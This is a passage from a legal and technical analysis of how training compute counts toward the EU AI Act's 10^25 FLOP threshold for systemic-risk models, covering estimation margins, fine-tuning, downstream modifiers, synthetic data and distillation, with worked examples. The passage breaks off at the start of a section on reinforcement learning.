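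| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Possible true value (FLOP) | Position relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | Either side |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 | Either side |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

Under the Guidelines, a provider in this band should act on the estimate itself, notifying at 1.2 × 10^25 and continuing to monitor its compute at 9.0 × 10^24. The Guidelines neither require a provider to add 30% before comparing its figure with the threshold nor allow it to subtract 30%.

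The Commission does not address what happens if a provider honestly estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the true total turns out to be 1.1 × 10^25. Article 51(2) refers to the computation used, not the provider's estimate of it. The better reading, though an inference, is that the margin sets how accurate an estimate must be and does not move the threshold. The presumption would then apply from the moment the true total passed 10^25 FLOP. A careful estimate within the margin should still help the provider explain why it had not notified earlier, since the duty to notify also depends on what it knew. A provider that deliberately chose the lowest defensible figure would have a weaker case, because that figure would not be its best judgement.

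Since the margin applies to the overall total, a provider does not need to estimate every part equally accurately. If pre-training makes up 80% of the estimate and is accurate to within 5%, the other 20% could be more than twice as large as estimated before the total was off by 30%. For most providers, measuring the main training run well is therefore more useful than refining small items. A provider close to the threshold can also reduce its uncertainty during training by replacing the assumed utilisation with the measured one.

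### The limits of each method

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation. It is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about how a developer builds its models. It also includes small operations that the shortcut leaves out, although these hardly affect the total.

The method's main weakness is that it cannot separate the compute that counts from other work on the same chips. A developer that runs evaluations on its training cluster would need to subtract the compute they use or run them on separate hardware. The method also fails when the work happens on hardware the developer cannot observe, as when the developer uses another company's model over the internet. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour, so the study suggests accepting average figures instead of individual logs for each chip.

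With the architecture-based method, a provider can attribute operations to each technique and estimate compute before training starts. The provider needs to know how many parameters are active, how long the texts are and how each phase works. Developers may consider this information more sensitive than their number of chips. The method's shortcut also doesn't suit designs that use the same parameters several times for each example, as many image models do.

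The study compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A gap of that size is a problem under the Commission's margin, because a provider that reported the lower figure when the higher was correct would be 40% out, and one that made the opposite mistake would be 29% out. Erben and colleagues suggest reporting the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which would keep the error below 20% in either case. In their annex, they recommend the harmonic mean instead, without explaining the change, and the Commission adopted neither method.

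### Checking a declared figure

Comparing a provider's two estimates would be the easiest check to introduce. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This threshold would miss a provider that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with three times as much. The comparison is also weaker because developers use the parameter count to calculate utilisation. A provider that reported half the true parameter count would also calculate half the true utilisation, perhaps 20% instead of 40%, and its two false estimates would agree.

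Chip hours let a regulator estimate training compute without knowing the model's design. For DeepSeek-V3, the reported hours imply between 1.9 × 10^24 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, assuming the usual 20% to 60% utilisation of the 16-bit peak. If the reported hours are correct, that run falls below the threshold. If the regulator also had to allow for the same utilisation of the 8-bit peak, the upper figure would double to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, and the check would be inconclusive.

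The provider still supplies the hours, which the study suggests checking against the electricity used in training or the records of cloud companies, which already track customers' use for billing. Cloud records can show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives only an upper limit on its training compute. A developer could also split its work between several cloud companies or own its data centre. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the study considers a voluntary system in which providers ask their cloud company for proof.

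Erben and colleagues propose that regulators look for undeclared training by keeping a map of large computing clusters and their owners, based on public announcements, reporting duties and chip sales. They mention satellite images and energy monitoring as a last resort. Their example of a reporting duty is a since-revoked 2023 US executive order that covered clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips have only a fiftieth of that peak, but at their measured speed they would reach the threshold in about five months. A map limited to the largest clusters would therefore miss some that can train a model past the threshold.

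Regulators could estimate training compute from a model's test results, but only roughly, because better algorithms and data also improve performance. Tamper-resistant logging on the chips would be more reliable, but the technology is not yet available, according to the study.

None of these checks is likely to detect a false figure close to the threshold, where a small understatement can put a model below it, but an employee who has seen the training logs could. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether the directive sufficiently protects people who work for AI developers and cloud companies.

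## Do fine-tuning and later versions count?

Compute that a provider uses to fine-tune its own model counts toward the 10^25 threshold. Recital 111 gives fine-tuning as an example of what to include. In Annex A.1 of its guidelines, the European Commission also tells providers to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which covers fine-tuning because it updates the model's weights.

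Fine-tuning usually adds little to the cumulative compute. Pre-training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 30 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% as much.

Developers can reduce fine-tuning compute further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small new matrices inserted into the model. This saves only about a third of the compute, because frozen parameters still take about 4 operations per token instead of the usual 6. The fine-tuning in the example would fall only to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, even if the new matrices held less than 1% of the parameters. The Guidelines do not mention LoRA, but training the matrices presumably counts as updating the model's parameters, because they become part of the model that people use.

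### Safety fine-tuning

Providers also fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions on building a weapon. Recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". Refusal training isn't intended to do that, so the recital, read alone, could leave out the compute it uses.

The European Commission tells providers to count "any" compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, with no exception for purpose. Safety fine-tuning doesn't fit the exclusions in Annex A.1 either. The closest is for "purely diagnostic processes", such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, because these leave the weights unchanged. If the provider then trains the model on the results, that training counts.

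A provider could still argue that an update which adds no capability doesn't count, because the Commission introduces parameter updates with "in particular", as an example of compute that contributes to capabilities. The argument is strongest for unlearning, a form of training that removes knowledge from a model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, expect unlearning to make a model perform worse in most cases. But the word "any" is hard to reconcile with this reading, and a count based on purpose would often be impractical, because the same round of fine-tuning can teach a model both to be helpful and to refuse. Counting the compute from all updates is safer, and at typical sizes it will rarely change a model's classification.

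### One model, one lifecycle

Whether a later version adds to an earlier total depends partly on whether the two are the same model. The European Commission acknowledges that this is hard to decide, because developers make new versions from existing ones through distillation, merging and quantisation (storing the weights in fewer bits). It therefore interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before and after release, presumably even if the product name changes. The provider keeps the model's documentation up to date and continues to assess its risks throughout that lifecycle.

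The European Commission's questions and answers, published before the Guidelines, said that different stages of development are not different models. The April 2025 draft of the Guidelines was less clear-cut. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick, reports that a provider's own modifications could create a new model under the draft. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* reports that another large pre-training run by the same company would also have produced a distinct model. The final Guidelines dropped the idea that a provider's own modifications could create a new model. They don't state that another large pre-training run produces one, but this follows naturally from a lifecycle that starts with the large pre-training run.

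Suppose a provider takes the weights of a two-year-old model and trains them on another 10 trillion tokens. That could be further development of the old model or the large pre-training run of a new one, and the Guidelines give no rule for deciding which. The compute total is the same either way, because Annex A.1 requires a provider that reuses weights to count the compute used to train them.

However, the answer can affect the provider's deadline. Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline throughout their lifecycle. The later deadline therefore covers an updated version of an old model but not a new model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) also treats the provider's later work as part of the old model's lifecycle. The law firm thinks a third party that significantly changes such a model after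 2 August 2025 should have duties for its modified version, though it expects questions about how this will work in practice.

### Three updates after release

Suppose a developer releases the 100-billion-parameter model in January 2027. Over the next 13 months it trains the model three more times, each time starting from the latest version.

| Stage | Tokens | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
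|---|---|---|---|
| Release, January 2027 | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Tone and refusals, April 2027 | 30 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 9.02 × 10^24 |
| Programming, September 2027 | 800 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 9.50 × 10^24 |
| New languages, February 2028 | 1.2 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.02 × 10^25 |

Under the Commission's approach, the compute for each update is added to the total, because the update builds on what the weights already contain. The last update adds only 8% to the compute used before release, but it takes the model past 10^25 FLOP. The two-week period for notifying the Commission probably starts when the developer commits to this update. Compute used to answer users' questions doesn't count, because it doesn't change what the model can do.

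The correct total is less certain if the developer makes the three versions side by side, each from the January weights. Counted separately, they total 9.02, 9.48 and 9.72 × 10^24 FLOP, all below the threshold, but all the work together still totals 1.02 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission's broad notion of a model supports a single total, since all three versions belong to one lifecycle, but its general rule supports separate totals, since the programming data contributed nothing to the version with new languages. The Guidelines do not address this case. Separate totals seem the better reading, because the threshold is a proxy for capability and no single version has benefited from all of the training.

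### What does "prior to deployment" mean?

Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". If deployment means first release, the developer's total stopped at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2027 and none of the updates count.

The European Commission evidently reads the recital's phrase differently. It asks providers to monitor their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", and monitoring after release would make little sense if the total could no longer grow. The Commission quotes the phrase in Annex A.1 without explaining it, and its own general rule sets no time limit.

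There are two ways to reconcile the texts. One is to read the recital's statement that the total "includes" compute used before deployment as allowing compute used afterwards to count too. The other is to treat each update as having its own deployment, so that the February version's training came before its deployment. The second reading is closer to the recital's wording but fits poorly with the idea that all the versions are one model.

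It also works badly for a model that learns continuously from its users, because there is no separate version to deploy. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish such a model from a chatbot that only remembers facts about a user. In their view, this memory changes the model's input and not the model itself, so it involves no training to count.

The Commission's reading is probably stronger, because the narrow reading would defeat the purpose of a cumulative count. Under the narrow reading, a developer could release an early version at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, keep training it for as long as it liked and never cross the threshold. A provider could still defend that reading in court, since Article 51(2) has no wording on timing and the recital's most natural meaning supports it.

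### Merged, averaged and reused weights

Developers can also make a new model from existing weights. They may merge two models with the same architecture by averaging their corresponding weights, or start training from an existing model's weights instead of random numbers. In both cases, the European Commission counts the compute used to train the existing weights toward the new model's total.

Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no compute. With 100 billion parameters each, it takes about 200 billion operations, one addition and one multiplication per pair of weights. Under Annex A.1, however, the total includes the compute used to train both models, so averaging two models trained with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If only the averaging counted, the developer could report practically nothing. The total follows from the general rule, because the averaged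 weights keep what the earlier training put into them. The Commission treats distillation differently, since the student learns from the parent's outputs and doesn't take over its weights.

Models that developers merge often descend from the same base. Suppose two models share a pre-training run of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and each then receives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP of separate fine-tuning. The merged model's total should be 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the two models' full totals would give 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which counts the shared run twice. The Guidelines do not discuss shared training, so this is an inference, based on the fact that the shared run happened only once. For the same reason, averaging several snapshots from one training run adds almost nothing to that run's compute.

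### When another company modifies the model

The rule on reused weights has no exception for weights that another company trained. A business that fine-tunes someone else's open model could therefore have a total above 10^25 FLOP after only a little training of its own. Any resulting duties depend on whether the business has become the provider of the modified model.

A downstream modifier is someone who changes an existing model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. According to recital 97, developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the original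 model's training compute.

The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. For example, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier would need to use about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or train the model further on roughly 4.9 trillion tokens.

The Guidelines refer to the two definitions in Annex A.1, so the original model's compute in this comparison is the cumulative total if the model has systemic risk and the narrow count if it does not. The modifier should presumably count its own compute the same way, because otherwise the two figures would not be comparable.

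It can also be unclear who counts as having modified a model, because some providers let customers fine-tune one over the internet without giving them its weights. The Commission decides this case by case and considers that control over the weights may be important. Later answers from the AI Office also tie a company's duties to how much it modifies a model and how much it controls the result, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

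### If the original figure is unknown

Many providers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission replaces it with a fixed threshold:

- **The original model has systemic risk.** The modifier compares its compute with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that uses 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to modify such a model becomes a provider.
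- **The original model does not have systemic risk.** The modifier compares its compute with a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A company that uses 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP does not become a provider.

These substitutes are nearly always stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute. If the systemic-risk model in the first example had taken 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a third would be about 1.7 × 10^25, and the company would be far below it. A modifier close to a substitute threshold therefore has good reason to estimate the original compute from what the provider has published about the model's size and data.

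### What a modifier must do

If the original model has no systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider generally has duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it used. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and report the compute that triggered the notice. The modifier also takes on the other duties for models with systemic risk.

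Under the one-third criterion, a modified model can apparently cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold without anyone having a duty to notify. Suppose a company uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that took 8.0 × 10^24. Under the rule on reused weights, the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25. But the company used less than a third of the original compute (about 2.7 × 10^24), so it doesn't become a provider, and the original provider isn't responsible for developing the modified version. The same gap can arise whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could respond that the criterion is only indicative and that the modification in this example caused a significant change.

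If the company had used 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have become the provider of a model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The presumption would then apply even though the original model was below the threshold.

### Why the test is relative

The European Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would allow far more retraining of small models than of large ones. By the shortcut for dense models, training P parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D operations, and fine-tuning all of them on d new tokens takes about 6 × P × d. The ratio of fine-tuning compute to original compute is then d/D, so a modifier who fine-tunes every parameter meets the criterion by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

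The cancellation is less exact for LoRA. A modifier that uses about 4 operations per parameter can train on half as many tokens as the original developer before reaching one third of the original compute. It could therefore train the model on 50% more new data than a company that updates every weight, without changing its legal position.

The Commission imposes duties above a third because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and to use enough data to raise copyright questions. It also thinks the original provider could not reasonably foresee the resulting change in systemic risk. It cites no measurements showing that these effects begin at a third.

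### Small modifications with large effects

The main objection to the one-third criterion is that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model greatly. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that removing skills or knowledge is much easier than adding them, which suggests that a modifier might weaken a model's safety training with very little compute. They also point out that a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do) may change while its capabilities stay the same. They did not test how often this happens, and conclude that only empirical studies can show how well compute predicts a change in behaviour.

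Their alternative is to test the model before and after the modification. In the version they prefer, the regulator scores the original and modified models in four broad areas of cognitive ability and adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. If the scores moved from 3.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 3.5 to 3.2, 2.5, 4.6 and 3.1, the total difference would be 1.2. A modified model would count as new if this total exceeded a threshold, which the study leaves policymakers to set.

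Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that testing for broad differences would not pick out a model that had improved at only a few specific tasks. Fine-tuning on laboratory methods for one type of pathogen might therefore go undetected under both their preferred test and the Commission's. They also describe comparing the original and modified models' answers question by question, which can detect narrower changes but depends heavily on the questions chosen. Adding a measure of propensities might help, but they leave that to future work.

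The study also considers using compute as a cheaper substitute for testing. The regulator would take one common technique, such as LoRA, apply it in varying amounts to several models and measure how their capabilities changed. It would set a compute threshold only if compute predicted those changes well enough. The Commission's criterion instead applies the same fraction to every technique.

Under the Commission's approach, the original provider of a systemic-risk model remains responsible for that model's risks, and the reasoning behind the criterion implies that the provider should anticipate the effects of smaller modifications. This may be too much to expect, because Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will be available soon.

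A company below the one-third mark can still have duties for the product it builds. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems have no compute threshold and depend on what a system is for and whether changes affect its compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system to rank job applicants and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even without fine-tuning. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

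## Do synthetic data and distillation count?

Compute that generates synthetic data counts toward the 10^25 threshold if the data is private and the model trains on it. The European Commission tells providers in Annex A.1 to include the forward passes used to generate data "that is not publicly accessible", including those for samples they later discard.

In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10. This fits how developers get good data from an imperfect model. A model that solves a hard mathematics problem once in ten attempts will almost always solve it at least once in 40. A developer that can check the answers trains on the roughly four correct solutions and deletes the rest, but it has used compute to generate all 40.

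### What does generating data cost?

Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes about 2 × P × T operations, where P is the number of active parameters in the generating model and T is the number of tokens the model processes.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 4 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion. Generation takes 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while training a new model of the same size once on the kept tokens takes 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer had kept every token, it would have needed to generate only 1 trillion, and generation would have taken a third as much compute as training.

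T should include both the text the generator reads and the text it writes, since both require forward passes. A model that condenses a 1,000-token web page into 500 tokens processes 1,500, so counting only the output would miss two thirds of the compute. Providers using the hardware-based method should also measure utilisation separately for generation. Chips usually run further below their peak when generating text than in training, so using the training utilisation rate would overstate the total.

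Many developers use another model to grade the synthetic samples and pick the best. The Commission mentions only the compute used to generate data, but grading also helps determine what the new model learns, so the compute used for it should probably count too under the general rule.

### Discarded samples and failed experiments

The European Commission excludes experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded". It gives the same reason as for excluding exploratory research, which is that this compute improves a model only through what people learn. An experiment must meet both conditions to be excluded, so if it fails but the developer later trains on its output, perhaps as examples of wrong answers, the compute counts.

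Whether deleted synthetic data is treated as discarded samples or as a failed experiment can change the compute total substantially. Suppose a developer uses its 100-billion-parameter model to write 500 billion tokens of legal exercises, which takes 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. It trains a small trial model on them, finds no improvement and deletes them all. None of that compute counts. If the developer had instead kept the best 1%, the full 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP would count, by the logic of the 100-sample example.

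The case is harder if the developer pools the legal exercises with 500 billion tokens of programming exercises, ranks everything by quality and keeps the top tenth, which contains no legal exercises. The developer could call the legal exercises a failed experiment, since it discarded all of them. They could also be ordinary discarded samples, because the developer ranked them against the programming exercises when choosing training data.

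The rules are better read as counting batches that supply no training data, although the Commission does not address them. Otherwise, a provider could divide its 100 samples into ten batches of ten, find that the best 10 came from only four batches, and report the other six as failed experiments. It would then count only 40 samples, while the Commission counts all 100. A provider has a stronger case for exclusion if its records show that it tested a method separately and dropped it before selecting any training data.

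The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is more lenient than the Commission about discarded work, at least for models. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute excludes discarded versions and branches of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Applied to data, that reasoning would exclude the 90 rejected samples, because their text never reaches the new model. The Commission instead considers whether the developer needed them to obtain the 10 it used.

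### Can a provider lower its total by publishing its data?

The European Commission excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". A developer that collects text from the web will pick up pages written by chatbots, but it often can't tell which ones, and it can't find out how much compute went into them.

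That reason does not apply to a developer that generates a dataset itself and then publishes it, but the exclusion as worded still covers this case because it depends only on whether the data is publicly accessible. Suppose a provider expects to use 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2.0 × 10^24 to generate private data, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. If it publishes the data before training, it can argue that its total is 8.5 × 10^24 and that it has nothing to notify.

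The Commission could object that the provider knows exactly which data is synthetic and how much compute was used to generate it. Recital 111 also lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include, without distinguishing between public and private data. Since the compute contributes equally to the model's capabilities whether the data is public or private, the exclusion is an exception to the general rule, and a court might read it narrowly. But the Guidelines do not prohibit publishing data to reduce a total, and a provider that relied on their plain wording would have a respectable argument. Erben and colleagues warned that any fixed definition of cumulative compute would reward designs that technically comply but defeat the definition's purpose.

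Several details would matter in such a dispute:

- **Access.** The Commission does not define "publicly accessible", so it is unclear whether a dataset qualifies if users must register, pay or accept a restrictive licence.
- **Timing.** The rule applies if a model "is trained on" private data, which suggests that publishing the data after training comes too late.
- **Rejected samples.** A provider might publish the 10 samples it kept and delete the other 90. The compute for all 100 produced the public data, so on the Commission's own logic all of it might fall outside the total.

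Publishing the data also helps competitors, who can train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. The exclusion gives a provider far from the threshold no reason to publish. If a provider just above the threshold used the exclusion to avoid the presumption, the Commission could still designate the model under Annex XIII.

### Data from other companies and from users

A provider may buy a private dataset or pay to generate one with another company's model. The rule for private data depends on what the new model trains on and does not mention who ran the generator. Read literally, it requires the provider to count the compute used to generate the data, even if that happened on someone else's chips. Under the opposite reading, a provider could exclude this compute from its total by hiring a contractor.

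If two companies train models on the same private dataset, each should presumably include all of the compute used to generate it. Neither total counts that compute twice, because each covers a separate model.

A buyer of synthetic data may not know the size of the model that generated it. A customer that generates text over the internet usually knows the number of tokens, because it pays by the token, and can assume a range for the generator's active parameters. If it generates 200 billion tokens and the generator has between 50 and 500 billion active parameters, the compute is between 2 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is at most 2% of the threshold, so the uncertainty hardly matters. With 5 trillion tokens, the range is 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which could change the trained model's classification. A buyer of a finished dataset also needs to know how much generated text the seller discarded,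 and may have to ask for that figure in the contract.

Compute used to answer users' questions doesn't count, but a provider may later train on some of the answers. Those answers are then private synthetic data, and the compute used to generate them falls within the wording of the rule. Extending the 100-sample example to them would be unreasonable, because a provider that selected a few good conversations would have to count all the compute it had used to serve its customers, even though it would have generated the other answers anyway. Counting only the selected conversations seems sensible, but the Commission hasn't set a limit.

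### Microsoft's objection

Before the Guidelines were final, Microsoft's paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025) asked for the synthetic-data requirement to be removed. The paper is in the German parliament's lobby register, where *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) identifies the author as Microsoft Deutschland GmbH. The company sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, a week before the Commission presented a draft of the Guidelines to the member states.

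Microsoft argued that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection with the data in the final training mixture. It said that developers are unlikely to use an entire synthetic dataset, and that isolating the compute behind the portions they do use is "technically infeasible".

The claim about partial use is plausible but largely irrelevant under the final rule. Discarded samples count, so a provider does not need to trace compute to the samples it kept. It needs either the generator's size and the total number of tokens the generator processed, or the chip hours for the whole job. A provider that runs the generator itself can record all of these.

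Microsoft also weakened its own objection elsewhere in the paper. It supported compute as a practical metric because providers would already have to track training compute for other purposes, such as calculating energy use, and it asked the Commission to accept robust estimates. The Commission agreed, allowing a 30% margin on the overall total.

The objection is stronger for old or mixed datasets. A company may have built one over several years with different models, combined it with human-written text and kept no record of what it rejected. It can often still calculate a range for the compute used. Suppose it knows that a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 2 trillion tokens of the final dataset, and that it kept between 20% and 100% of what the model generated. Generation then took between 2.8 × 10^23 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If everything else comes to 6.0 × 10^24, the model is below the threshold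 either way. If everything else comes to 9.0 × 10^24, the total is between 9.3 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, and the company can't tell without the missing records whether the model crosses the threshold.

"Technically infeasible" is therefore too strong for data that a developer generates now, though some providers will have trouble reconstructing the compute used for data they generated earlier. The Commission also could not easily drop the requirement through non-binding Guidelines, since recital 111 expressly mentions synthetic data generation.

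### How much synthetic data do developers use?

Leading developers publish too little to show how much of their compute goes into synthetic data. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They report that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for R1 on post-training, but this figure does not isolate data generation and excludes any synthetic data made for pre-training. Microsoft's submission is evidence that developers use synthetic data in large pre-training runs and reject part of it, but it contains no quantities.

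By the compute formula, generating synthetic data for a dense model that trains once on each token adds s × G / (3 × k) times the training compute. Here s is the synthetic share of the training tokens, k is the share of generated tokens that the developer keeps, and G is the generator's size divided by the new model's size.

| Synthetic share of training data | Share of generated tokens kept | Generator's size relative to new model | Compute added to training |
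|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | Same | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | Same | 33% |
| 40% | 50% | Same | 27% |
| 40% | 50% | One tenth | 3% |
| 40% | 10% | Same | 133% |

These are illustrations, not estimates of what any company does. They leave out the generator's input text, which would raise the figures, and repeated training on the same data, which would lower them. In the third row, a model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute would reach a total of about 1.01 × 10^25. The synthetic share alone is a poor guide to the added compute, because the second row adds more compute than the third with a quarter as much synthetic data.

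### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a parent model. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent, but not the compute used for the parent's forward passes while the student learns.

Whether the parent model's forward passes count depends partly on what the student model is trained on. In the simpler form of distillation, the student trains on text that the parent generates. This text is synthetic data, so the forward passes used to generate it count unless the text is publicly accessible.

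In the other form, the parent processes existing text and calculates the probability of every possible next token at each point. After "The judge adjourned the", it might give "hearing" 60%, "case" 25% and "trial" 10%. Training adjusts the student to match these probabilities, which carry more information than the single word in the original text. The parent generates no text, and the existing text may be public and entirely human-written.

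The annex does not define synthetic data or mention output probabilities. A provider could argue that the parent's passes generate no data and that the Commission meant to keep parents out of the total. But the exclusion covers only compute used to "train" a parent. Calculating the student's error, and therefore each change to its weights, also requires the parent's probabilities. The passes therefore contribute to the student's capabilities and, arguably, directly to its parameter updates. Counting them also fits Erben and colleagues' recommendation to include all compute that contributes directly to parameter updates unless a specific exclusion applies.

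The choice of what to count can change the total severalfold. Suppose a dense parent model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is distilled into a student with 20 billion parameters using 10 trillion tokens.

| What the student's total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Training the student and running the parent | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Both of these and training the parent | 4.5 × 10^25 |

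Running the parent takes almost seven times as much compute as training the student. With 12 trillion tokens, the student's total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if running the parent counts and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP if it does not.

The Commission does not explain why it leaves out the parent's training. One likely reason is that counting it would put every student of a parent above 10^25 FLOP into the systemic-risk class, even a model small enough to run on a phone. Another is that the parent may have learned from an older model, which had a parent of its own, so the calculation could go back indefinitely. A student's provider would often have no access to the compute figures for those models.

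The exclusion makes compute a weaker proxy for capability. A student can acquire skills that took its parent far more compute to develop than the student's own total shows. The gap is widest if a developer trains a large parent only to teach a smaller model and never releases the parent. Recital 97, which the AI Office quoted in its April 2025 consultation paper, ties the duties for general-purpose models to their release on the market. It leaves out models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. The developer might therefore claim that it has no duties for the parent and that the student is below the threshold. The Commission could reply that, under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but the annex does not settle the point.

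### A provider's own small version

Many providers distil their own large models into smaller versions. Section 2.2 of the European Commission's Guidelines, on a model's lifecycle, lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use to develop a single "model". This is in tension with Annex A.1, which treats the larger model's training as separate and lets the provider leave it out.

If the small version belongs to the same model as the large version, it shares the large version's classification and duties. The exclusion for parent models would not remove the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large version in the example, because that is the model's own compute. This reading follows the Commission's broad notion of a model.

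If the small version is a separate model, its total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption does not apply. The Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and a student that starts from random weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens has arguably had such a run of its own.

The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", and each side can cite this phrase. It might mean that a small version can leave out its parent's training even when both belong to one model. It might instead refer to a model that trains on its own outputs, in which case it only prevents the provider from counting the same training twice. The pre-training of such a model still counts, because the total includes all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

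The separate-model reading seems better for a student with a large training run of its own. Otherwise the exclusion would have no effect when a developer distils its own model, which is a common case. The argument is weaker for a brief round of distillation that only adjusts an existing version. If the provider makes the student by removing layers from the parent and training what remains, treating it as a separate model does not exclude the parent's training compute, because the rule on reused weights counts that compute.

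Treating the two versions as one model may have milder consequences than it seems. According to Microsoft's paper, the third draft of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, would have spared providers from repeating safety measures for "safely derived models", including distilled ones. The original model had to have completed the Code's risk process, and the derived model could not score higher than the original on leading tests of general capability or create new systemic risks. Microsoft wanted to let the derived model score higher in some categories, but not in most.

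## Does reinforcement learning count?

Most of the compute used for reinforcement learning appears to count toward the 10^25 threshold. The annex to the European Commission's Guidelines has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, so a provider has to apply the general rules to each part of the process.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, and training then makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. Pre-training doesn't need the first step because the developer already has the text the model learns from. Developers first used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to make answers more helpful and polite. They now also use it to teach mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, which takes far more attempts.

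### How one training step works

1. **Generate.** The developer gives the model a batch of tasks, such as 1,000 programming problems, and the model produces perhaps 64 attempts at each. Each attempt is called a rollout. If the model can use tools, a rollout may alternate many times between the model's commands and the results that come back.
2. **Score.** For a task with a checkable answer, a program compares the answer with the correct one or runs tests on the code. For other tasks, the developer may use a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a grader, which is a language model with written marking instructions.
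3. **Update.** The computer runs the rollouts through the model again, in forward and backward passes, and changes the weights. The updated model then generates the rollouts for the next step.

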